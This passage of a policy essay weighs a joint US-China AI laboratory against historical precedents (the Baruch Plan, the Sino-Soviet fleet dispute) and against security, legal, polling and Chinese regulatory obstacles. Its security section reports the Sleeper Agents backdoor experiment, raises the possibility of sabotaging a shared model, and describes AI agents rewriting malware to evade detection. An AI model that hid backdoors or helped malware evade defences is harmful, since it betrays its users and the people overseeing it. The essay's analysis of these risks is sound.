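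Congress's fear of leaks explains this better than relative gains do. Nobody in Washington expected Britain to use a bomb against the United States, but early in 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had received secrets from a British physicist, Alan Nunn May. A leading state may therefore refuse to share with an ally because it fears the ally will leak the secret. A president's promise to share may also be unreliable. Roosevelt had signed an agreement with Churchill, but it did not bind Congress, which had never heard of it.

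Secrecy protected the American nuclear monopoly only briefly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain did in 1952. Washington resumed close nuclear cooperation with London only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite. By then refusing to share could no longer keep the bomb from Britain, and both countries were worried about the Soviet Union. If the United States behaves similarly with AI, it will be most willing to share with China when China has almost caught up and needs the offer least.

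Ronald Reagan wanted to share earlier than that. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. The Soviet government feared that the United States, once protected, could strike first without suffering retaliation. Reagan responded by offering the Soviet Union the technology, which is roughly Fearon's remedy for preventive war. He repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously, since the United States would not even share its milking machines. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defence research to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

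Reagan seems to have meant what he said, but the technology did not exist yet, he had little more than two years left in office, and his own government was restricting exports of much less sensitive equipment to the Soviet bloc. Fourteen months later, he and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy their countries' intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could watch the missiles being destroyed, and neither country had to trust the other to hand over its best technology.

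An American president who offered China a half share in a superintelligence laboratory while stopping Chinese companies from renting chips would get a similar reply. A rival learns very little from words alone, because a government that meant to cheat would say the same things. Fearon's work on war suggests that a believable signal has to be something such a government would be unwilling to do. Sending chips would qualify, since the United States could release them in instalments but could not take them back once they had arrived. That would also make them the hardest part of the lead to recover if the deal fell apart.

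## Would a trailing state accept a junior place?

In theory, the trailing state gains more from pooling than the leader does. Suppose the trailing state values each outcome as the leader did in the earlier illustration, with an equal share worth 40. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and racing carries a 10% risk of losing control, an equal joint project improves the leader's expected result by 9 points and the trailing state's by 117.

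Trailing states have still turned down such offers. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb, rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international ownership. In 1958 China wanted modern submarines but rejected a joint fleet with its ally, the Soviet Union.

A trailing state might refuse partly because leaders seldom offer an equal share. If the United States and China had votes in proportion to their compute, China would have about 12%, based on Epoch AI's figures. A trailing state may also fear that the terms will keep it behind, because it would stop its own programme while the leader kept some of its advantage outside the project. It may have to admit inspectors before it gets anything in return, and it can't take back what they learn if the leader then withdraws. The leader can also cut off access to its technology once the trailing state relies on it.

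These fears all concern what happens if the leader behaves badly. But a government that considers itself a great power may also dislike the lower status of a junior place, even if the leader keeps every promise.

### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945 Stalin agreed that a United Nations commission should study the control of atomic energy. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out what to propose. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the committee's report, published in March 1946.

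The consultants thought that inspection alone would not stop countries from building bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the raw materials, run every plant with a military use and carry out all weapons research (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Countries could still have civilian power stations, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed the Authority could make useless for bombs. This plan is probably the closest any government has come to considering something like a joint AI laboratory with a monopoly.

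*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) accepted that the American atomic monopoly would end, but left the timetable to negotiation. It said the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. It insisted only that the Authority start with raw materials. American bomb plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition. The report assured its readers that if the plan broke down, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which would have given a Soviet reader good reason to refuse.

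President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch made it harsher. The original had relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his June 14, 1946 speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing such punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he shifted mining and refining from the Authority to private industry.

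Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a draft treaty that reversed the order of events. The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, gives the draft's deadlines.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | All countries outlaw atomic weapons |
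| American bombs | The United States gives them up once the control system is working | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | International punishment that no country can veto | Each country passes its own penalties within six months, and the Security Council veto remains |

Each government wanted the other to go first. Zaidi and Dafoe call the American sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint that July. He said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. The fault was partly in the original plan, which also began with raw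 materials.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued mostly about the veto. Several Americans, including Acheson and Wallace, thought this was a waste of time because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even with war, and a veto could not stop them. But the veto protected the Soviet Union from the Authority's everyday decisions. The United States and its friends had a majority at the UN, and the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control body to be American in practice.

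The commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

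### Could better terms have won Stalin over?

Wallace thought a trailing state might accept a junior place. In a letter to Truman, published as *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946), he asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the atomic bomb, long-range bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of their coast, and the United States had none of these. He wrote that Russia had become a major power after 25 years of isolation and believed it was entitled to be recognized as one. He wanted a treaty with a definite sequence of steps, so that the United States could not decide at each stage whether to continue. Truman asked him to resign that September.

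Soviet cables described by the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* lend this view some support. On November 7, 1946, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested to Stalin that the Soviet Union propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved two days later. This was a change in the Soviet position. In July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko had told the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

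But Molotov wanted to place the inspectors under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the cables don't show that he or Stalin wanted a deal. Skobel'tsyn had warned in October that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and needed a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan to do that.

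One reason to think Stalin would have refused any terms is that he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before there was an American proposal to reject. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he opposed foreign inspectors and was confident of catching up. Inspectors might have weakened his hold on the country and would have shown the Americans where to bomb, and some American generals did favour a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had several problems, each enough to make it fail, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union that was willing to be the junior power or already equal in strength.

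This second reading has better evidence. Gromyko, who had negotiated for Stalin, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either. Stalin may therefore have refused partly because he expected the United States to keep its bombs. No American plan tested that expectation, because they all left giving up American bombs until last.

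American confidence also made the terms worse. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20. Officials who accepted Groves's estimate saw little need for a generous offer.

### Mao and the joint fleet

A dozen years later the Soviet Union was the leading state and China the trailing one. They were allies with a common ideology, and Moscow was already helping China build an atomic bomb. In April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed a long-wave radio station in China to communicate with submarines in the Pacific. Moscow offered to pay 70 million of the 110 million roubles it would cost. The Chinese wanted the station but insisted on paying for it and owning it themselves.

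That June China asked for help with nuclear submarines. The Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, responded in July by proposing a joint fleet. According to the Chinese minutes of their meeting on July 22, Mao Zedong accused the Soviets of trusting only Russians and looking down on the Chinese. He asked whether they would like joint ownership of China's army, industry and schools as well. He said he would rather withdraw the request for submarines than hand over the coast.

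Nikita Khrushchev flew to Beijing nine days later, blamed a misunderstanding and dropped the fleet proposal. On August 3 the two governments agreed that China would own the radio station and the Soviet Union would help build it. Mao had been willing to take Soviet technology all along, but he objected to sharing control of it with a stronger partner on Chinese territory.

The nuclear help did not last. In October 1957 Moscow had promised China a sample bomb and the technical data to make its own. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not send them for the time being, because it was negotiating a test ban with the United States and Britain. The next summer it withdrew more than a thousand specialists from China. The quarrel over the fleet was one cause, but Khrushchev also disliked Mao's shelling of islands held by Taiwan in August 1958 and wanted better relations with Washington.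 China tested a bomb without Soviet help in October 1964.

Goldstein and Salib's OpenSeek would answer some of Mao's complaints, since China would own half of it and have its own version of the model. It would still be the kind of joint ownership he refused. The broken nuclear promise also suggests that he was right to worry about dependence. The Soviet Union cut off China, its closest ally, within two years of promising it a bomb, and an American president could find reasons to do the same to a rival.

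### How China bargains now

The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations with the United States in fields where it sees itself as behind. It has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI at all. Resisting talks makes sense for a government that expects to be stronger later, because an agreement signed now would reflect its present weakness. Looser chip controls would also help China catch up sooner.

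Chinese officials suspect that American proposals on safety are meant to keep China behind. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. Chinese state media called the idea a ploy to delay China, and a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The suspicion was easy to believe because Amodei also wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China and stop its companies from renting data centres abroad, so China would have slowed down with less compute than before. Molotov had similarly called the Baruch Plan a device for preserving the American nuclear monopoly.

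The officials also think the danger comes mainly from the other side. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote on September 13 that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He promised more international cooperation on AI, especially with developing countries, but did not mention the talks with the United States. A government that takes this view will expect Washington to make the first concession.

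China may be dropping its demand for chips as a condition for AI talks. One adviser to the government told The Economist that China may no longer feel the need to link the two, because Chinese laboratories have released several impressive models since April. Later events fit his account. Xi agreed to the AI dialogue in September without any announced concession on chips, and in November he discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington had tightened its controls. But China gives up very little by talking. A joint laboratory would need an agreement on compute, and China would surely demand chips again as part of it.

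Some Chinese experts doubt that American restrictions work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, written after its author met several of them in Tokyo, concludes that AI is repeating an old cycle in which Chinese progress follows each new set of restrictions. Anyone in Beijing who believes this, despite Moonshot's worries about its rented chips, will see less reason to accept a junior place in return for American technology.

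Chinese scholars who favour cooperation have modest aims. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, argues that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. She asks Washington to stop viewing every question about AI in terms of "technological containment", and proposes expert talks, better communication about incidents and joint discussion of safety tests. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants China and the United States to see each other as "co-risk bearers". He also warns that their military systems are too sensitive for much transparency soon, and denies that cooperation would amount to a "G2" in which they ran the world's AI.

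An article in China-US Focus reports that many in China think building institutions for cooperation in sensitive technology is not worth the risk while distrust is so deep. A paper from Tsinghua's CISS, where Xiao and Sun work, recommends that the two governments "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". Pooling would do the reverse, because the two countries would develop those capabilities together.

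Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told The Economist before the September summit that even a joint working group was unlikely, and that progress might take "some accident or crisis". The summit went slightly further than he expected but did not move towards shared development. These scholars are not the Party leadership, and a serious American offer of a half share in a joint laboratory might get a different answer. Such an offer would be new to them, since the American proposals they have had to judge so far would have left China behind.

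### Europe, Britain, India and the Gulf

Countries further behind have a harder choice. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without frontier AI must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". If it adopts American or Chinese models, the supplier can raise prices, withhold the best versions or cut off access. If it avoids them, its economy and armed forces fall behind. Open models only partly solve this problem, because they lag behind the best closed ones and their developers may stop releasing them.

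Abecassis and colleagues propose a multinational project among middle powers. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Managers would have enough independence to act quickly. Abecassis and colleagues think the project could recruit well, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of those 87 have moved to American companies, and the project would have to persuade them to leave.

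Compute is the plan's main weakness. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI clusters equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues project that a single leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, about as much as the European Union has committed to its entire AI data centre programme. They hope the participating countries can make up some of the difference by linking existing centres and betting on new methods. They also assume that American companies will keep selling chips to these countries, so Washington could stop the project.

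A small member would have a junior place here too, because rights would follow contributions. But several states of similar size would share control, so cutting off a member would be harder than if a single state led the project. Even a project that never reached the frontier might give its members more bargaining power with Washington and Beijing.

The plan comes from researchers, and governments have so far shown their own preferences mainly through smaller deals.

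- **The European Union** wants capacity of its own. When the European Commission announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, it compared them to a CERN for AI, but it meant a European one.
- **Britain** has tried to be both independent and America's partner. Its AI plan of January 2025 said the country should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". In September it signed a technology agreement with the United States, which Washington suspended three months later during a trade dispute.
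- **India** has paid for shared chips and home-grown models since 2024. It has long objected to junior status in other fields, and never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else.
- **The Gulf states** have been the most willing to accept an American lead. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The next year the United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with American companies running much of the computing.

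The Gulf states have money and energy but no frontier developers, so they would give up little by accepting a junior place. States with more AI development of their own would give up more, and China has the most of any trailing state.

### Does near-parity help?

If China nearly caught up, the United States would lose less by sharing, and China would no longer have to bargain from a weaker position. This table uses the same illustration as for the leader to show each state's gain from an equal joint project compared with racing, again assuming a 10% risk of losing control in a race.

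| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's gain | Trailing state's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 63 |
| 60% | 45 | 81 |
| 80% | 9 | 117 |
| 90% | −9 | 135 |

The two states' gains from pooling always add up to 126, because any rise in one state's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Near-parity makes an equal split acceptable to both, but it doesn't increase the total value of pooling. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would want a share worth about 50 of the 80 points available, leaving its rival with 30. The rival should accept on these numbers, but they don't account for pride or the danger that the leader will later break its word.

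Zaidi and Dafoe likewise think equal strength would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find in the 1940s. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But each country continued to build its weapons separately.

Near-parity also has drawbacks. A state that is catching up may prefer to wait. According to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, Wallace accepted that the Soviet Union might stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons, but he still wanted to negotiate. In a close race, each side can also persuade itself that it is about to win. If each believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would demand about 50 of the 80 points, and no division could satisfy both. A trailing state that already has good models also gains less from access to the leader's.

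Near-parity in models probably makes agreements on limits much more likely and pooling somewhat more likely. For now, Beijing would want a share that reflected the quality of its models, and Washington could cite its lead in chips to argue for giving China less. If the new American controls widen the gap in models as well, China's past practice suggests that it will put off serious bargaining until it has caught up again.

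## Resistance from US security agencies, Congress and voters

Even if China accepted terms for a joint laboratory, the American president would have to persuade the rest of the US government. The security agencies would probably object first.

### The security case

American forces already use frontier models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. Foreign spies use such models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an apparently Russian hacking group that used the company's Claude models against Ukrainian and other European governments. The group's AI agents checked whether security software had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected.

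Spies also value software flaws that their targets don't know about. If the United States and China ran the same model, each could find the flaws that the other was exploiting. Ordinary computer users might be safer, but the National Security Agency (NSA) would lose some of its ability to spy on China.

The agencies would also worry about what Chinese engineers might hide in a shared model, and Beijing would have the same fear about American engineers. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A saboteur could in principle hide something similar in a base model that both armed forces later adapted.

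Staff could take knowledge home as well. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while building a business in China. A joint laboratory would have to give Chinese staff legal access to much of that knowledge. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that American officials are suspicious even of unofficial AI talks between academics and retired officials, and allege that China sends spies to these talks.

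Chinese law adds to the suspicion. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work. Rules from 2021 also require makers of network products to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches, and the Chinese government denies that it makes companies spy abroad. American law also lets the government demand data from companies, sometimes in secret, but companies can challenge such demands in court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone. A Chinese engineer would be much less able to refuse. The two governments could exempt the laboratory's staff from such duties, but American agencies would struggle to check that China respected the exemption.

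### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models. They also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million, which they said left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

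The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes their warning of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". They recommended, among other things, that American companies secretly give suspected distillers altered answers.

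Two days later Anthropic published its own figures for exchanges with Claude that it attributed to Chinese developers.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

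The periods differ, so the totals are hard to compare. Per day, DeepSeek's traffic was about half of Alibaba's.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military according to Anthropic, had uploaded footage of a single person from a network of hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Another request exposed login details for a Russian government database. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* adds that Claude coded 16 tools for suppressing air defences in Taiwan. If the allegations are true, Chinese companies unintentionally sent military secrets to an American competitor, and China's security agencies also have reason to oppose a shared laboratory.

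China's commerce ministry had already rejected the American agencies' accusations as groundless on September 9. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that developers everywhere used distillation and that American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, but said China was still willing to hold the AI dialogue. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

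Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and wants tighter restrictions on them, and outsiders can't easily check its records. But the ministry defended distillation rather than denying that Chinese companies did it. Its complaint about double standards has some merit, because authors and news organisations are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. The fake identities and stolen credit cards that Anthropic describes are harder to defend as normal practice.

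The dispute had reached Congress by June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. Scott and Warren are the senior Republican and Democrat on the committee that oversees export controls, so they would have a say in any joint laboratory.

So far the accusations have not stopped the two governments from talking. In April the White House accused actors, mostly Chinese ones, of copying American models, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) suggested this could complicate Trump's trip to Beijing. The trip went ahead, and in September, 17 days after the agencies' accusations, the governments announced their incident channel. But the channel gives China no technology, so the agencies had much less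 reason to oppose it.

### Does the knowledge spread anyway?

A supporter of pooling can answer that the United States is already failing to keep its AI knowledge at home. Chinese companies learn from American models by distilling them, and Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that Washington can stop this. Researchers also publish their methods, and some developers release their weights. Ding took files from Google even though there was no joint laboratory. If much of the knowledge will leak anyway, the United States gives up less by sharing it and might at least get inspections in return.

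This is a good answer to the claim that exclusion keeps American methods secret, but a weaker one to the fear of losing a lead of several months. A company that distils a model gets its answers and sometimes its written reasoning, but not the weights or the full recipe for training the next one, and it has to wait until the model exists. Defences can slow it down further. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up, and moved to models with weaker safeguards. In a joint laboratory, Chinese engineers would see the weights and methods from the start.

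Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that foreign laboratories can feed abilities copied from other models into military and surveillance systems without those models' safeguards. A joint laboratory could agree on safeguards for the shared model, but each government would probably want to remove some of them for its own armed forces.

### The legal steps

A joint laboratory would need export licences even if nothing left the United States. Under Commerce Department rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country. An engineer in California who explained a restricted chip design to a Chinese colleague would need a licence. Published information is exempt, but a joint laboratory's most valuable knowledge would be secret.

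Export controls on model weights have been less stable. The AI Diffusion Framework would also have required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it was withdrawn. The Commerce Department still relied on export controls when it made Anthropic withdraw its two models in June 2026. Some possible partners are also on the Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. They include Z.ai and, as The Wire China notes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

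A merger such as OpenSeek would break a second set of rules. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred American companies from entering joint ventures with Chinese partners to develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, can exempt a deal that serves the national interest after consulting other departments. Congress wrote limits on such investments into law in December 2025, which makes the policy harder for a president to abandon altogether.

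If the laboratory handled classified information, its staff would need clearances, which a 1995 executive order generally reserves for American citizens. An agency can give a foreign expert limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the government would release to that person's country, and only if investigators can check the person's last ten years. Few Chinese engineers could meet these conditions. A president could rewrite the order, or the laboratory could keep its own work unclassified and let each country build secret military versions elsewhere.

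Congress has used its control of spending to block cooperation with China before. Since 2011 a clause in spending laws, the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically allows it. NASA can also proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that a project carries no risk of transferring technology with security implications. It did so in 2023 to let researchers apply to study Chinese moon samples. A joint AI laboratory would exist to share such technology, so no official could honestly give the same certification.

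The Wolf Amendment also covers the White House science office, which Kratsios runs, but not the Energy or Commerce Department. Either department could run a joint laboratory without violating the amendment, though Congress could easily extend the ban to both in the next spending bill.

If the joint laboratory required a treaty, 34 senators could block it. A president could avoid that vote by using an executive agreement, as Jimmy Carter did in 1979 for scientific cooperation with China. But when the two governments renewed that agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. A joint laboratory would therefore need a new agreement or a major change to the old one.

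Some members of Congress want further restrictions. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban Americans from doing AI research with Chinese organisations. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, would stop federal agencies from using AI developed by companies in China and other hostile countries. If the act covered a joint US-Chinese laboratory, the US government might help pay for a model that its own agencies could not use. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 3, 2027, but its supporters can reintroduce it.

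### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump gave the country's top intelligence official, Jay Clayton, the lead on AI policy. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will head a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI. The task force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and it will report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The article mentions no deadline for the task force's work.

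The members of the Super Intelligence Force include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Bessent. Clayton will also lead broader discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

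A joint laboratory would conflict with the task force's stated purpose, and the official responsible for stopping foreign spies would be well placed to oppose it. Trump holds a similar view, and in September he rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". But if he changed his mind, the task force could help him. Clayton, a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, may be more willing than career intelligence officers to follow the president. Clayton's support would make it harder for Congress to dismiss an agreement as naive.

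### What voters oppose and what nobody has asked them

Polls show that Americans distrust China and want AI developers to be careful. The surveys below come from the Pew Research Center, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. All date from 2025, before this year's accusations and summits.

| Survey | What it asked US adults | Result |
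|---|---|---|
| Pew, March, 3,605 adults | Do you have a favourable or unfavourable opinion of China? | 77% unfavourable |
| Pew, same survey | Is China a partner, a competitor or an enemy? | 56% competitor, 33% enemy |
| Chicago Council, July, about 2,100 adults | Should the United States cooperate and engage with China, or work to limit its power? | 53% cooperate |
| Gallup, April and May, 3,128 adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as quickly as possible |
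| Future of Life Institute, September and October, 2,000 adults | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% only once it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The Pew and Chicago Council results conflict less than they seem to, because many people who dislike China evidently still prefer cooperating with it to trying to hold it back. But respondents may have taken cooperation to mean trade or climate talks rather than work on military technology.

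The questions on AI safety do not mention China. Someone who supports slower development might change her mind if told that Chinese companies would not slow down. In the same Gallup survey, about four in five respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Respondents also preferred working with a broad group of allies and friendly countries to working alone, which is closer to Belfield's plan than to OpenSeek.

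None of these surveys asked whether the United States and China should build AI together, share weights or divide chips equally. The results give a president some reason to expect support for safety rules and talks, but they don't show how voters would react to a joint laboratory. The low opinion of China suggests that such a laboratory would be easy to campaign against.

The wording of poll questions would make a large difference to measured public support. In a July 2015 Washington Post–ABC poll, 56% of respondents supported the new nuclear deal with Iran after hearing a description that included the inspections and the lifting of sanctions. The same month, Pew asked people who had heard of the deal whether they approved of it, without describing its terms, and 38% did. Results for a joint laboratory could vary similarly, depending on whether a pollster mentioned inspections or the transfer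 of American technology to China.

### When presidents have gone ahead anyway

Barack Obama carried out the Iran deal although majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it. He had not submitted it as a treaty, so opponents needed 60 Senate votes to bring a resolution against it to a final vote, and they got 58. The deal took effect in January 2016, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018.

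Jimmy Carter went further in December 1978, when he recognised the government in Beijing and announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. He had negotiated in secret and did not ask the Senate to approve ending the treaty. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court threw out the case. The recognition stood, but Congress passed a law committing the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons.

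The Obama administration also defied the ban on scientific cooperation with China in 2011, when the White House science office spent about $3,500 hosting Chinese officials. Congress's auditors said this broke the law, but the Justice Department said Congress could not stop the president from conducting diplomacy. A president could use that argument to defend negotiations over a joint laboratory, but it would be a much weaker defence of the laboratory itself, because running a data centre is hard to describe as diplomacy.

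The case closest to AI is TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In 2024 Congress voted by large majorities to ban the app on security grounds unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump declined to enforce it for a year while he negotiated. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping just under a fifth. Public support for a ban had already fallen from 50% of adults in March 2023 to 34% in early 2025, according to Pew. Trump also overruled security objections when he allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China.

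In most of these cases, the president signed an agreement, waived a restriction or declined to enforce a law, and needed little new money from Congress. A joint laboratory would need billions of dollars and new licences for years, so its opponents could try again to block it with every budget. They could also allow an agreement but delay it by attaching conditions. The Reagan administration signed a civil nuclear agreement with China in 1985. Congress approved it but required the president to certify first that China was meeting conditions on nuclear proliferation, and no president did so until Bill Clinton in January 1998.

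## Could one model satisfy the Chinese Communist Party?

The Party would not need to win over a legislature like the US Congress, but it has strict rules about what an AI model may tell the public. Companies in China must test their models' political answers before launch, and an ordinary American model would probably fail. Goldstein and Salib propose building an American and a Chinese version on one shared base model. The Chinese rules make this harder because they also cover the data used to train the base.

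### What a public model has to pass

The main rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published on July 13, 2023, according to Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023). They require providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes patriotism, harmony and, as the Party understands them, democracy and freedom. They also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image.

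A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public goes through these steps:

1. It tests its training data and its model against a national standard.
2. It files the results with the regulator's local office, which can put its own questions to the model.
3. If the regulator approves, it adds the service to a public list. An app that only uses a model already on the list needs a simpler registration.
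4. After launch, the company monitors what users ask, cuts off those who keep entering banned material, and tests the model again after major updates.

Companies regularly pass the regulator's review. The regulator added 48 services and 46 apps in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and another 72 services and 49 apps in March and April.

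The current test, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It is officially a recommended standard, but it was written to support registration. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist values.

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
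| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
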